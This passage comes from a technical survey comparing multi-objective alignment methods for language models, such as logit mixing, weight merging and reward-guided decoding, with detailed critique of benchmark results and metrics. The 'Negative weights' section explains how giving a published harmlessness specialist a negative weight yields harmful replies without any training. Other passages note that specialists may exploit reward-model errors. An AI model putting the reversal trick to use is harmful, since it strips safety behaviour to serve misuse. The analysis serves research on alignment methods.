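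MATO also adjusts the weights as the reply grows. Objective k's working weight is proportional to w_k exp(−R̂_k/τ), where R̂_k now stands for its total over the tokens so far, so an objective that lags gains weight. With τ set to 1, as in the paper, a user who asks for (0.2, 0.8) gets equal working weights once the second objective leads by log 4 ≈ 1.39, and beyond that the first has the larger working weight. That lead may be small in a long reply, because the totals add up over all its tokens. In the (0.2, 0.8) example that Luo and colleagues plot, the objective with the larger requested weight still finished ahead.

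The adjustment brings back the problem of scale. A prompt that asks for pirate slang changes many words and may quickly build up a large total, whereas a prompt that asks for accuracy may change few. MATO would then reduce the weight on slang as if that objective were already well met. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation does not show that the rewards are comparable across objectives.

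The evaluation of MATO used 945 questions, each with four preferences such as vivid style or suitability for a beginner, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 on every preference. With Qwen3-8B, the average score was 3.66 without any preferences, 4.19 with all four in an ordinary prompt, and 4.30 with MATO. The ordinary prompt achieved about 83% of MATO's gain. A further test varied the number of preferences. OPAD, an earlier method, puts all the preferences into one prompt and amplifies that prompt's effect.

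| Preferences | Ordinary prompt | OPAD | MATO | MATO, seconds per token in sequence | MATO, seconds per token in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | 4.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.36 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.15 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Ordinary prompting takes 0.06 seconds per token, and Luo and colleagues concede that it may be the better choice for two to four objectives when speed matters. MATO's lead is clearer with six or more objectives, but every method then satisfies the preferences much less well than it does with fewer.

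The researchers also varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 to test whether a user can control the balance, which average scores do not show. Writing the weights into the prompt gave high rewards but poorly spread trade-offs. MATO's trade-offs were better spread. The methods that trained on the two objectives produced smooth fronts but generally lower rewards.

All the checks on MATO's rewards relied on language models as judges. The rewards matched the judges' ranking of the objectives with 66 to 72% accuracy, but the judges could score poor replies too highly. When asked for a sentence using "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit", MATO with a 0.6B model produced text that began "The bench kid line ride sit" and received full marks for background knowledge.

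A description also works only if the base model can interpret it. "Cheerful and amusing" is easy to interpret, but a company's unwritten house style probably appears nowhere in the training data. The prompt would then hardly change the predictions, and the rewards would carry little information. Luo and colleagues suggest a short round of fine-tuning to strengthen the base model's response to preferences, but this would reintroduce the training that MATO avoids.

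## Experiments that compare mixing with merging

A fair way to compare mixing and merging is to train one set of specialist models and combine them both ways. Shi and colleagues did this on four tasks when they introduced MOD.

| Task | Starting model | Specialists tuned for | Training | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | LLaMA-2-7B, first tuned on summaries | Quality, faithfulness | PPO | 2,000 |
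| Helpful assistant | LLaMA-2-7B, first tuned on dialogues | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | PPO | 2,000 |
| Safety alignment | Alpaca-7B | Better replies, safer replies | f-DPO | 200 |
| HelpSteer | Mistral-7B, first tuned on the HelpSteer data | Helpfulness, complexity, verbosity | f-DPO | 200 |

f-DPO is direct preference optimisation with another f-divergence in place of the usual KL penalty. The researchers trained specialists under reverse KL, under the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), and under two α-divergences, with α at 0.3 and 0.5, which lie between reverse and forward KL. The merged models always used the preference vector as their coefficients, without the search over coefficients that Rame and colleagues also describe.

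### Two objectives at a time

The researchers tried eleven weightings, in steps of 0.1, on Reddit summaries. MOD's Pareto front lay mostly above that of the merged models, and also above that of MORLHF. The PPO runs for MORLHF lasted 100 batches each and probably ended before reaching the optimum.

On the assistant task, mixing clearly beat merging for all three pairs of objectives, but it trailed MORLHF when balancing harmlessness against humour. A likely reason is that a model trained on both rewards can learn replies that score well on both, which neither specialist was rewarded for doing. Conflict between the two objectives is a less likely explanation, because the humour specialist scored 0.45 on harmlessness and the harmless specialist scored 0.61 on humour, whereas the helpful specialist had negative scores on both.

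For safety alignment, the retraining baseline was MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation), which needs no reward model. For the best policy, w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, so

R_2 = (β log(π/π_ref) − w_1R_1)/w_2 + constant

MODPO puts this expression into the DPO loss for the second objective's preference labels and takes R_1 from the first specialist. It still needs a training run for every preference vector. With perfect training, MODPO would reach the same whole-reply target that MOD approximates. In practice, MOD scored slightly below MODPO and generally above merging under all four penalties.

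### The 12.8% gain

The best-known result from Shi and colleagues is a 12.8% gain for mixing over merging when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour have equal weights. The table compares the scores of the two combined models with those of the three specialists, and with the scores from picking one specialist at random for each prompt.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
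| Helpful specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmless specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Random specialist | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Merged | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Mixed (MOD) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The gain is 0.05 points, from 0.39 to 0.44. Expressing it as a percentage makes it look larger than it is, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward would shrink the percentage gain to 3.6% without changing how the models compare. On each objective, the specialists' scores are between 2 and 3 points apart, so 0.05 is about 2% of the range.

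Merging did worse than the random choice on average, on harmlessness and on humour. That contradicts the first hypothesis of Rame and colleagues, which requires a merged model to at least match the random choice on every objective. Mixing beat the random choice on average, though not on helpfulness.

Neither combined model came close to the humour specialist, whose average was 0.66. Shi and colleagues report ten weightings that give all three objectives some weight, and at each one a single specialist had a higher weighted reward than both the mixed and the merged model. This is compatible with the theory, since a specialist can get a higher reward by diverging further from the reference model. The case for mixing then depends on how far each model diverged, which the experiments did not measure.

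### Same weights, different balances

Mixing had the higher weighted reward at seven of the ten weightings. Merging had the higher reward at the other three, which all gave helpfulness at least 40% of the weight: (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with helpfulness listed first. At all ten weightings, the merged model was more helpful than the mixed one but less harmless and less humorous.

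The 12.8% gain depends partly on the rule for choosing merging coefficients. The merged model with coefficients of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) scored 0.09, 0.58 and 0.66 on the three objectives, for an average of 0.44, the same as the equal-weight mix. A provider that searched for good coefficients instead of copying the preference vector could have closed the gap without any training.

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that copying left up to 24.7% of the attainable utility unused on a summarisation task. They argue that no fixed coefficients can suit every prompt, since a risky question offers different trade-offs from a harmless one. Their method instead uses a small network to compute the coefficients. At each layer, it takes the model's internal state as input and sets how much of each adapter's output to add. An evolutionary search generates many such networks and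 keeps those that extend the front, and the provider then selects one for each preference vector. This is more complicated than rewarded soups, but it still runs the base model only once per token.

Better coefficients would not remove all of mixing's advantage. The mix with weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) matched the equal-weight merge on helpfulness, at 0.49. It was somewhat less harmless, at 0.10 compared with 0.22, and much more humorous, at 0.91 compared with 0.46. Mixing therefore reached balances that none of the merged models in the table did.

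### Who did the scoring

The two PPO tasks used the same reward models to train the specialists and to score the results, so a specialist that had learned to exploit a reward model's mistakes would score higher than it should. Mixing might benefit from this more than merging, because it preserves each specialist's predictions more exactly, including any exploits. There is some reason to suspect the humour reward, which came from a classifier that separates humorous from non-humorous text. When a user asked what two-factor authentication was, the humour specialist only asked what the user meant by it.

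The f-DPO tasks are better in this respect, because their specialists learned from preference labels and separate reward models graded the results. But each score is based on only 200 prompts, and Shi and colleagues give no margins of error.

Greedy decoding ruled out a direct measurement of KL divergence, but the researchers could easily have made a rough check. The reference model can compute the probability of any reply, so they could have compared its average log-probability for mixed and merged replies with the same weights. If the merged replies were much closer to the reference, merging's lower reward could be a reasonable tradeoff.

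### Specialists that stopped training early

For HelpSteer, Shi and colleagues stopped training after three epochs to see how well mixing and merging work with imperfect specialists. They combined all three specialists at equal weights and scored the replies on the three training objectives, plus correctness and coherence. The table shows the average of the five scores.

| Penalty in training | Mixed | Merged | Mean of the three specialists | Best specialist |
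|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 59.52 | 57.78 | 58.15 | 58.95 |
| JSD | 59.41 | 57.59 | 57.91 | 58.48 |
| α = 0.3 | 56.02 | 54.43 | 55.90 | 57.19 |
| α = 0.5 | 56.39 | 51.71 | 55.77 | 56.85 |

Mixing scored higher than merging under every penalty, and the merged model always scored below the mean of its specialists. The worst case was α = 0.5, where the merged model scored 33.60 on verbosity while its three specialists scored 35.21, 45.18 and 43.87, so merging evidently lost some of what all three had learned. These results are stronger evidence against plain merging than the 12.8% figure because they repeat across four sets of specialists and the grader was not used to train them.

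The comparison with the best specialist is less favourable to MOD. The mix came first under reverse KL and JSD, but under both α-divergences one specialist did better alone. These are also the two cases that used a different combining rule. For JSD, the researchers' code simply averaged log-probabilities, as it did for reverse KL, to avoid numerical problems. With an α-divergence it chose the token with the highest

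(w_1/π_1^α + … + w_M/π_M^α)^(−1/α)

This rule penalises disagreement between specialists more heavily than a geometric mean does. The specialists also differ from row to row, so the rule may not explain the results. Still, the experiments support MOD mainly in its simplest form, the weighted average of log-probabilities.

### Three TÜLU models

Shi and colleagues mixed three models from the TÜLU family: a 7B coding model, a 13B model that had learned safety from dialogues, and a 13B model that had learned from general feedback. They tested the mixes on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), grade-school arithmetic (GSM), programming problems and a test for toxic replies. The table lists the weights in the order code, safety, general.

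| Model or weights | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Programming | Toxic replies (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.68 | 5.0 |
| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.20 | 0.0 |
| General model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.40 | 1.1 |
| Mix (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 21.95 | 0.01 |
| Mix (0.57, 0.10, 0.33) | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.37 | 0.63 |
| Mix (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.12 | 0.58 |

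The paper's abstract reports gains of 7.9 to 33.3% over the code model alone for the best combination, shown in the last row. The 33.3% is the rise in arithmetic from 33 to 44, but each of the other two models scored above 44 on its own. Compared with the best individual model in the mix on each test, the mix scored about 7% higher in reasoning and 8% higher in programming, but 11% lower in arithmetic. It also produced a few toxic replies, while the safety model produced none.

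The remaining gains are still useful. All three mixes scored higher on reasoning than any of their member models, and answers on these tests are either right or wrong, so a reward model could not have inflated the results. The researchers also say they did not choose the three weightings carefully.

Mixing the three models with equal weights gave a programming score of 21.95, lower than that of any member, including the two that were poor at programming. An equal mix of only the code and safety models scored 36.59. A plausible explanation is that even a few errors can break a program. With two chat models in the mix, they can override the code model at some token, and the code model then has to continue a program that it would not have begun that way. Raising the code model's weight from zero to a third therefore does not guarantee better code.

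The experiment with models of different sizes had no merged model to compare against. It is evidence that mixing is flexible, but it doesn't show whether mixing works better than merging when both are possible.

### Negative weights

Shi and colleagues obtained the harmful replies on the safety task by giving harmlessness a negative weight. With weights of (1, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, the replies scored −8.26 on harmlessness. This score fell to −11.96 with weights of (2, −1) and to −14.88 with (5, −4). Helpfulness rose from 7.28 to a peak of 8.68 at (4, −3), then fell to 7.49. Some of the fall in harmlessness may come from the growing weight on the helpful specialist, because the two objectives conflict.

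Merging still produced coherent text with weights of (2, −1), but failed completely from (3, −2) onwards. This failure doesn't prevent misuse, since anyone who has the specialists can mix them instead. A company that hosts the models can reject negative weights. Once it has published a harmlessness specialist and other models that share the tokenizer, it can no longer do this, and an attacker could give the harmlessness specialist a negative weight instead of training an unsafe model. An objective such as brevity is much less of a risk, because reversing it only produces long replies.

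### Later comparisons

Most later papers that test both mixing and merging use them as baselines for a method of their own. An exception is *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* by Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), who had proposed neither. They combined ten adapters for Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each adapter was trained on a cluster of related tasks. They tested the system on 256 tasks, including question answering and translation, without indicating which task each question came from. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives correct answers a higher probability.

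Averaging the ten models' predictions worked better than merging their weights, both with equal coefficients and with coefficients learned from data, but it took ten passes through the network per token. To avoid the extra passes, Lotfi and colleagues trained one new adapter to imitate the learned mix. This adapter did slightly better than an equal mix but required a second round of training. When merging, they combined the two thin matrices of each adapter separately. Merging the full matrices was only slightly better, so this shortcut was not the main reason that merging did worse.

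Routing, a variant of merging in which the coefficients vary with the input and the layer, beat every form of mixing and came close to a system that was given the task in advance. This supports Kong and colleagues' criticism of fixed coefficients. Merging with coefficients that varied by layer but not by input did worse than merging with one set for the whole network, so the benefit of routing seems to come from adapting to the input.

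Mixing did better than plain merging in this study, but the mixing method was different from MOD's. Lotfi and colleagues averaged probabilities, which consistently did better than averaging logits. They cite earlier work that criticises logits because their scale varies between models. The best way to average also depends on the task. When a question belongs to one of many tasks, often only one or two of the ten adapters can answer it, and those should have the most influence. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. The ordinary average is about 0.46, but the geometric mean is only 0.09 before rescaling, so one model's low probability can suppress the right answer. In alignment the same effect is useful, because it favours compromises. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* reports the opposite ranking, but in tests where all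 the members attempted the same task.

MOD did badly in two papers. *Swiss-Knife* compared mixing with merging on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, using 120 prompts at each of seven weightings, and merging did much better.

| Measure | Merging | MOD |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.650 | 0.348 |
| Safety | 0.964 | 0.992 |
| Honesty | 0.602 | 0.410 |
| Combined score | 0.708 | 0.474 |
| Area covered by the front | 0.506 | 0.163 |

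The results with all the weight on helpfulness cast doubt on this. At that setting, merging and mixing should both reduce to the helpfulness specialist and give the same replies, apart from chance. Yet the merged model had a combined score of 0.688 and MOD had 0.494. The two baselines must have differed in something other than the combining rule, such as the underlying models or the decoding settings. The difference at this setting accounts for most of the overall gap, so the result is weak evidence about merging itself.

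*EMORL* (2025) reports that combining logits as MOD does produced incoherent text, with a fluency score of only 0.16 and a best overall reward of 0.59. The paper attributes this to the specialists' predictions being too disconnected to form coherent sentences, and proposes combining the models' internal states instead. Shi and colleagues' specialists stayed fluent when their logits were mixed with ordinary weights, so logit mixing does not always have this effect. It may depend on how far training has moved the specialists from their common starting point, so the unmeasured KL divergence matters here too.

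*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) is broader than any of these experiments, with 14 objectives, 200 preference vectors and 15 baselines. In its seven two-objective comparisons, its own method's Pareto front lay beyond those of MOD and rewarded soups at every weighting, and close to that of MORLHF. If its baselines were sound, further training can achieve better trade-offs between objectives than mixing or merging alone.

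## Experiments that compare guidance with mixing and merging

Experiments can compare mixing and merging on the same set of specialist models, but guidance needs its own guides. If a guided system outscores a mix, the reason may therefore be better training rather than the method itself. The main experiments are also limited because they all steer models from 2023: Alpaca, Llama 2 and Tulu 2.

### Two scores for a set of trade-offs

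An experiment yields one result per preference vector, and researchers usually summarize these results with two numbers. The first, hypervolume (HV), is the size of the region that the results cover together, counting overlaps once. A result with average rewards q covers every combination of scores that lies between q and a reference point z on all objectives, where z is worse than any result. The hypervolume is an area for two objectives and a volume for three.

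The second number, the mean inner product (MIP), is the average weighted reward:

MIP = (1/N) Σ_n ( w_1^(n) q_1^(n) + … + w_M^(n) q_M^(n) )

where q^(n) holds the rewards that the system earned when the user asked for w^(n), and N is the number of preference vectors. The covered areas and average weighted rewards that earlier sections gave for PARM are its HV and MIP.

The two can disagree. Suppose three systems each answer three requests, and z is (0, 0).

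| System | Rewards for (1, 0) | Rewards for (0.5, 0.5) | Rewards for (0, 1) | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the request | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 4) | 11 | 3.67 |
| Reverses the request | (1, 4) | (3, 3) | (4, 1) | 11 | 1.67 |
| Ignores the request | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 9 | 3.00 |

HV does not depend on which request led to which result, so it cannot distinguish the first two systems. The system that reverses every request scores higher on HV but lower on MIP than the one that ignores requests. A high HV means that good trade-offs exist somewhere among the settings. When MIP is high, users get high rewards on the objectives they asked for, but a system can achieve this without offering any choice.

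HV also depends on an arbitrary reference point, z. With z at (0, 0), the two results (5, 1) and (1, 5) together cover an area of 9, the same as the single result (3, 3). With z at (−2, −2), the pair covers 33 and the single result 25, so a more distant reference point favours systems with a wider range of results. Lin and colleagues define HV this way but do not report which reference point they used. MIP depends on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model's scores. Adding a constant to those scores raises every system's MIP by the same amount, so differences in MIP are meaningful but percentage differences are not. Neither measure includes KL divergence, so a system can improve both by moving further from the base model.

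### Separate guides against merging

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM, which uses a separate ARM for each objective, with rewarded soups and with retraining the model for each weighting of the objectives. All three methods started from Alpaca-7B and used a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GPT-4 compared each system's replies to 500 prompts with plain Alpaca's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each score was the system's share of wins plus half its share of ties. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than rewarded soups, and about the same trade-offs as retraining.

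Using GPT-4 as the judge is a strength because no system had trained on its scores. The sample of 500 prompts is also reasonable, since it gives scores near 50% a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

The weakness of this comparison is that it did not match the strength of alignment across systems. The soups' coefficients summed to one, whereas GenARM's followed the rule described earlier, under which the harmlessness coefficient could reach 5. If the guides had fitted their data perfectly, GenARM would have had an effective KL penalty of 0.01/5 = 0.002 at the harmless extreme, where the soup's specialist had trained with 0.01. At the helpful extreme, the figures would have been 0.5 for GenARM and 0.1 for the specialist. GenARM's settings therefore called for a larger departure from the reference model than the soup's at the harmless extreme and a smaller one at the helpful extreme.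 This does not invalidate the front, which shows only what the systems can reach, but without KL measurements nobody can tell how much of GenARM's lead came from the difference in strength.

Because of the unusual rule, the experiment also did not test whether users get the balance they request. A user who wants to weight both qualities equally has no obvious pair of coefficients to choose. Xu and colleagues do show one GenARM reply with equal coefficients, to someone who wants to post a tweet that looks like the president's. The helpful specialist recommended using the president's profile photo, and the harmless specialist refused. GenARM warned of legal trouble and suggested a parody account, a compromise of the sort the exact formula favours.

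This experiment did not include mixing. Mixing had usually beaten plain merging in Shi and colleagues' tests, so a win over merging does not show whether guidance is better than mixing. The researchers also steered Alpaca-65B with the 7B guides and obtained a front, but they had no 65B specialists to compare it with.

### Merging, mixing and guidance on one task

Lin and colleagues introduced PARM, the single guide that takes the preference vector as an input, and added mixing to the comparison. They used the same dataset and base model, trained on 8,000 pairs of replies, and tested eleven balances on 1,500 prompts. Two public reward models scored the replies. Merging and mixing used the same two DPO specialists, trained with the same settings as GenARM's guides. If those settings include the penalty of 0.01, all the methods had the same nominal KL penalty, which makes this comparison better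 matched than the earlier one.

*UniARM* repeated the experiment with a limit of 512 tokens per reply instead of 1,024, and added its own method.

| Method | HV, Lin and colleagues | MIP, Lin and colleagues | HV, *UniARM* | MIP, *UniARM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (rewarded soups) | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 |
| Mixing (MOD) | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| Separate ARMs (GenARM) | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
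| One conditioned ARM (PARM) | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| One conditioned ARM (UniARM) | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |

Mixing beat merging on both measures in both runs, with an HV about 29% higher. Neither group had proposed either method, so these results strengthen the case for mixing that Shi and colleagues made from their own experiments.

Whether mixing or separate ARMs did better depends on the measure. GenARM had the higher HV, but in the first run its MIP was lower than even that of merging. GenARM's guides could produce good balances, but not at the weights where users would expect them. This may be because, as an earlier section explained, most settings favour one guide's objective if that guide's scores vary more than the other's.

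A provider could correct this without training by searching the eleven settings on validation prompts, as Rame and colleagues suggest for merging. The search can only raise a method's MIP on those prompts, and it should help most where the nominal weights are most misleading. HV is the better guide to what separate ARMs offer if the provider is willing to run this search. If the provider instead passes users' weights straight to the decoder, MIP matters more, and mixing was the safer choice.

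GenARM's MIP is also unstable. It rose by 0.98 between the two runs, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for merging, mixing and PARM, while GenARM's HV hardly changed. Some detail of training or decoding must affect how its weights translate into results, so a single MIP figure for separate ARMs is not very reliable.

PARM beat mixing on both measures in both runs. It needed no more computation per reply, but it trained for two epochs, compared with one for each specialist in the run by Lin and colleagues. PARM also trained on the whole range of preference vectors, while each specialist trained on a single objective. A merged model whose adapters had trained together, such as conditional language policies, would be a closer match to PARM. Lin and colleagues include that method in their count of models but not in their experiments.

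The ablation suggests that joint training only partly explains PARM's lead. It used three jointly trained versions of the guide, with adapters of similar size.

| Version of the guide | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal middle matrix (from an earlier method, Panacea) | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| Preference-dependent part only | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| Shared and preference-dependent parts (PARM) | 113.38 | 2.59 |

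The diagonal version only lets the preference vector rescale directions that the adapter has already learned. This version's HV was barely above that of separate ARMs, and its MIP was below that of mixing. Training one guide on every balance of preferences therefore does not guarantee an advantage over mixing.

Example replies from Lin and colleagues show that control can be uneven. When a user asked how to embarrass someone in public, with 40% of the weight on harmlessness, PARM proposed a humiliating nickname and a prank. At 70%, it called the idea inadvisable but still listed ways to do it. It stopped giving suggestions only when all the weight was on harmlessness. Another user asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. At equal weights, the reply opened by promising steps to "reduce the risk of getting caught", which fits the helpful extreme, but then recommended accurate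 claims with valid documents, which fits the harmless one. The theory of token-by-token combination predicts errors in the opening words, but two examples cannot establish the cause.

### Larger bases and a third objective

The researchers lacked the resources to train full-size specialists for a larger base model, so this comparison excludes ordinary mixing and merging. The only non-guidance method left is weak-to-strong MOD, which steers the large model with small specialists. The table gives HV and MIP, in that order.

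| Test | Weak-to-strong MOD | Separate ARMs | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives, 7B guides, Alpaca-65B (Lin and colleagues) | 96.57 / 2.94 | 114.76 / 1.81 | 121.73 / 3.46 | – |
| Two objectives, 7B guides, Alpaca-65B (*UniARM*) | – | 111.72 / 1.99 | 120.85 / 3.52 | 131.81 / 3.76 |
| Three objectives, 1.1B guides, Llama-2-7B-Chat (Lin and colleagues) | 42.92 / 0.92 | 44.38 / 0.93 | 82.12 / 1.42 | – |
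| Three objectives, 7B guides, Tulu-2-13B (*UniARM*) | – | 97.37 / 1.07 | 119.16 / 1.21 | 125.62 / 1.34 |

At 65B, the better method again depends on the measure. Separate ARMs had a 19% higher HV than weak-to-strong MOD, but a MIP 1.13 lower. With three objectives, the two methods, which have similar decoding rules, nearly tied on both measures.

PARM's HV in that three-objective test was 85% higher than that of separate ARMs, the largest lead in any of these experiments. Both methods trained for one epoch, so longer training cannot explain the lead. However, HV is a volume, so it exaggerates differences on individual objectives. Increasing every result's distance from the reference point by only 23% on each of the three objectives would raise HV by 85%. For two objectives, PARM's 14% lead over separate ARMs corresponds to 7% on each.

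PARM's three-objective lead over separate ARMs also shrank in the second test, which used 7B guides and Tulu-2-13B. Its HV was 22% higher, or about 7% on each objective, and its lead in MIP fell from 0.49 to 0.14. The cause is unclear because the second test used larger guides, much shorter replies and stronger guidance. Still, three separate guides may not always conflict as badly as they seemed to in the first test.

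UniARM had the best results in every experiment that included it. Its lead over mixing at 7B is large (129.16 to 88.73), but part of it may come from training on reward models' labels. An outside judge, such as GPT-4 in the GenARM experiment, would show how much of the lead users might notice.

### Value guidance against fine-tuned specialists

Carleton and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They guided Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters with MAVIS, which adds the scores of small value models. They tested every pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and also paired summary quality with factual accuracy. For merging and mixing, they trained PPO specialists on 10,000 prompts. At 7B they also trained MORLHF models for each pair, at weights in steps of 0.2. They also compared MAVIS with a model that takes the preference vector in its prompt, trained by the method of Gupta and colleagues.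 The evaluation used 100 prompts with three replies each.

MAVIS's front lay beyond those of merging and mixing for both datasets and both model sizes, and it matched or exceeded the MORLHF front. The prompt-conditioned model reached or passed MAVIS's front in places, but it followed the requested weights much less closely.

Of these groups, only Carleton and colleagues measured KL divergence. Their figures for the PPO specialists also apply to the ends of the merging and mixing fronts, because a single specialist generates the replies there.

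| Objective and base model | MAVIS reward | MAVIS KL | PPO reward | PPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 7B | 2.31 | 18.6 | 2.10 | 17.8 |
| Harmlessness, 7B | 2.66 | 4.7 | 2.46 | 4.2 |
| Humour, 7B | 2.38 | 3.8 | 2.36 | 10.4 |
| Helpfulness, 13B | 2.54 | 24.1 | 2.45 | 24.2 |
| Harmlessness, 13B | 2.77 | 11.3 | 2.76 | 11.4 |
| Humour, 13B | 2.47 | 9.2 | 2.48 | 12.1 |

The humour guide for the 7B model matched the specialist's reward with about a third of the divergence. At 13B, the guides and specialists had practically equal rewards for harmlessness and humour. These results make it unlikely that MAVIS performs better only because it diverges more from the base model, at least at the ends of the range.

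The comparison is also least fair at the ends, because MAVIS's training continued until it beat the baselines on the test prompts. Using separate validation prompts to decide when to stop would have avoided the problem.

The middle of the front is better evidence, but the researchers chose the strength of guidance separately for each weighting. For helpfulness against harmlessness at 7B, their multiplier was 7 with all the weight on harmlessness, 10 with all the weight on helpfulness, and 12 for most mixtures. They do not tabulate the mixtures' KL divergence from the base model, which may be higher than the specialists'. At 13B the multiplier stayed between 17 and 18 for every weighting, so that front is a cleaner test, and MAVIS still did better.

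The baselines were also handicapped. For the 13B model, PPO targeted a KL divergence of 15 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, and the two runs started with different penalties. For MOD, such a mismatch distorts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness that a given weight produces, but it doesn't necessarily make the whole Pareto front worse.

The three-objective test of the distilled value model, described earlier, kept the multiplier fixed at 12 and did not include mixing. The model's weighted reward averaged 0.95 over the six weightings, compared with 0.79 for rewarded soups. Rewarded soups scored higher only when helpfulness had 60% of the weight.

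### How certain the win rates are

MAVIS's training targets came from reward models, so it is important to check its results with an outside judge. Carleton and colleagues used the language model Qwen 2.5 72B to compare replies at equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. It judged each of 100 pairs twice, with the replies in reverse order the second time. The win rate is the number of verdicts for MAVIS divided by 200.

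The two verdicts on each pair are about the same replies, so they are not independent. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 100. For the 56.5% win rate over MOD, this gives a standard error of √(0.565 × 0.435/100) ≈ 0.050 and a 95% margin of 9.7 percentage points. The table shows the resulting ranges.

| Opponent | Win rate, 7B (%) | 95% range | Win rate, 13B (%) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
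| Mixing (MOD) | 56.5 | 47–66 | 59.5 | 50–69 |
| Merging (rewarded soups) | 67.5 | 58–77 | 62.0 | 52–72 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | 35.5 | 26–45 | 62.0 | 52–72 |

The lead over merging is clear at both sizes. The lead over mixing at 7B could be chance, because the range would be 50 to 63 even if all 200 verdicts were independent.

Ties complicate this reading because they count against the win rate, so two evenly matched methods could each win less than 50% of the judge's verdicts. The results table doesn't report the number of ties, but if they made up a tenth of the verdicts, MOD would have won only 33.5% and MAVIS's lead would be convincing. Ties could also make MAVIS's loss to the prompt-conditioned model at 7B narrower than it looks, though they would have to make up at least 29% of the verdicts for that result to be a draw.

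A sample from the 13B tests shows one way mixing can fail. The user asked for an opinion of strippers, and the weights were 40% on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. MOD kept repeating "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question. Please try again." MAVIS gave a coherent but evasive answer. Such repetition may have little effect on a harmlessness score, so average rewards can conceal it.

### The rerun of PARM

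MAVIS clearly beat PARM at extreme weights, as an earlier section reported. The result at equal weights is inconclusive, because MAVIS's 52% win rate has a 95% range of 42% to 62%.

Carleton and colleagues trained PARM with its original procedure but changed how it generated replies. They sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of always taking the most likely token, as PARM's code does, and doubled both coefficients to strengthen the guide. They used the first 100 of the 1,500 test prompts. For MAVIS, they chose a guidance strength from 1.0 to 3.2 separately for each balance.

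These changes may have hurt PARM. Its decoding rule allows any token, whereas MAVIS considers only the 40 most likely, so PARM can sample unlikely tokens that MAVIS excludes. PARM's printed reply at equal weights begins with the non-word "řipport". MAVIS did not, however, have the unfair advantage of a much larger KL divergence. At equal weights the divergences were 29.9 for PARM and 30.4 for MAVIS, and with all the weight on helpfulness PARM's was larger, at 23.3 compared with 17.7. A fair test would tune both methods on validation prompts or run PARM as its designers did.

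### Objectives that pay for influence

All the guides so far add up weighted rewards. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* replaces the sum with a game. In economics, common agency is a situation in which several parties pay one agent to act for them. Here each objective is a paying party and the frozen model is the agent. An ARM gives candidate token a the reward q_j(a) on objective j. That objective offers a payment y_j(a) of between zero and w_j q_j(a) for choosing a, and the model responds with

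π(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp( (y_1(a) + … + y_M(a))/τ )

where π_0 is the frozen model and τ plays the part of β. This is ordinary guidance with payments in place of weighted rewards. Each objective's payments maximise the average of w_j q_j(a) − y_j(a), its value from the chosen token minus what it pays.

The algorithm starts with a set of payments and finds the best payments for each objective while holding the others fixed. It repeats this until the payments settle, and it must run this whole process at every step of the reply. The paper proves that the game has only one equilibrium policy. It also proves that, assuming the algorithm settles, it does so at a point where no small change helps.

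In the running example, the blunt answer A, the refusal B and the careful answer C are equally likely under the frozen model. With equal weights, their values are 1.10, 0 and 0.69 for the helpfulness objective, and 0, 1.10 and 0.69 for the harmlessness objective. A first payment is worthwhile for an objective only if a candidate's value exceeds the average by more than τ, which follows from setting the slope of the objective's payoff to zero.

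| Setting | Ordinary guidance (A, B, C) | Common-agency game (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| τ = 0.25 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 |

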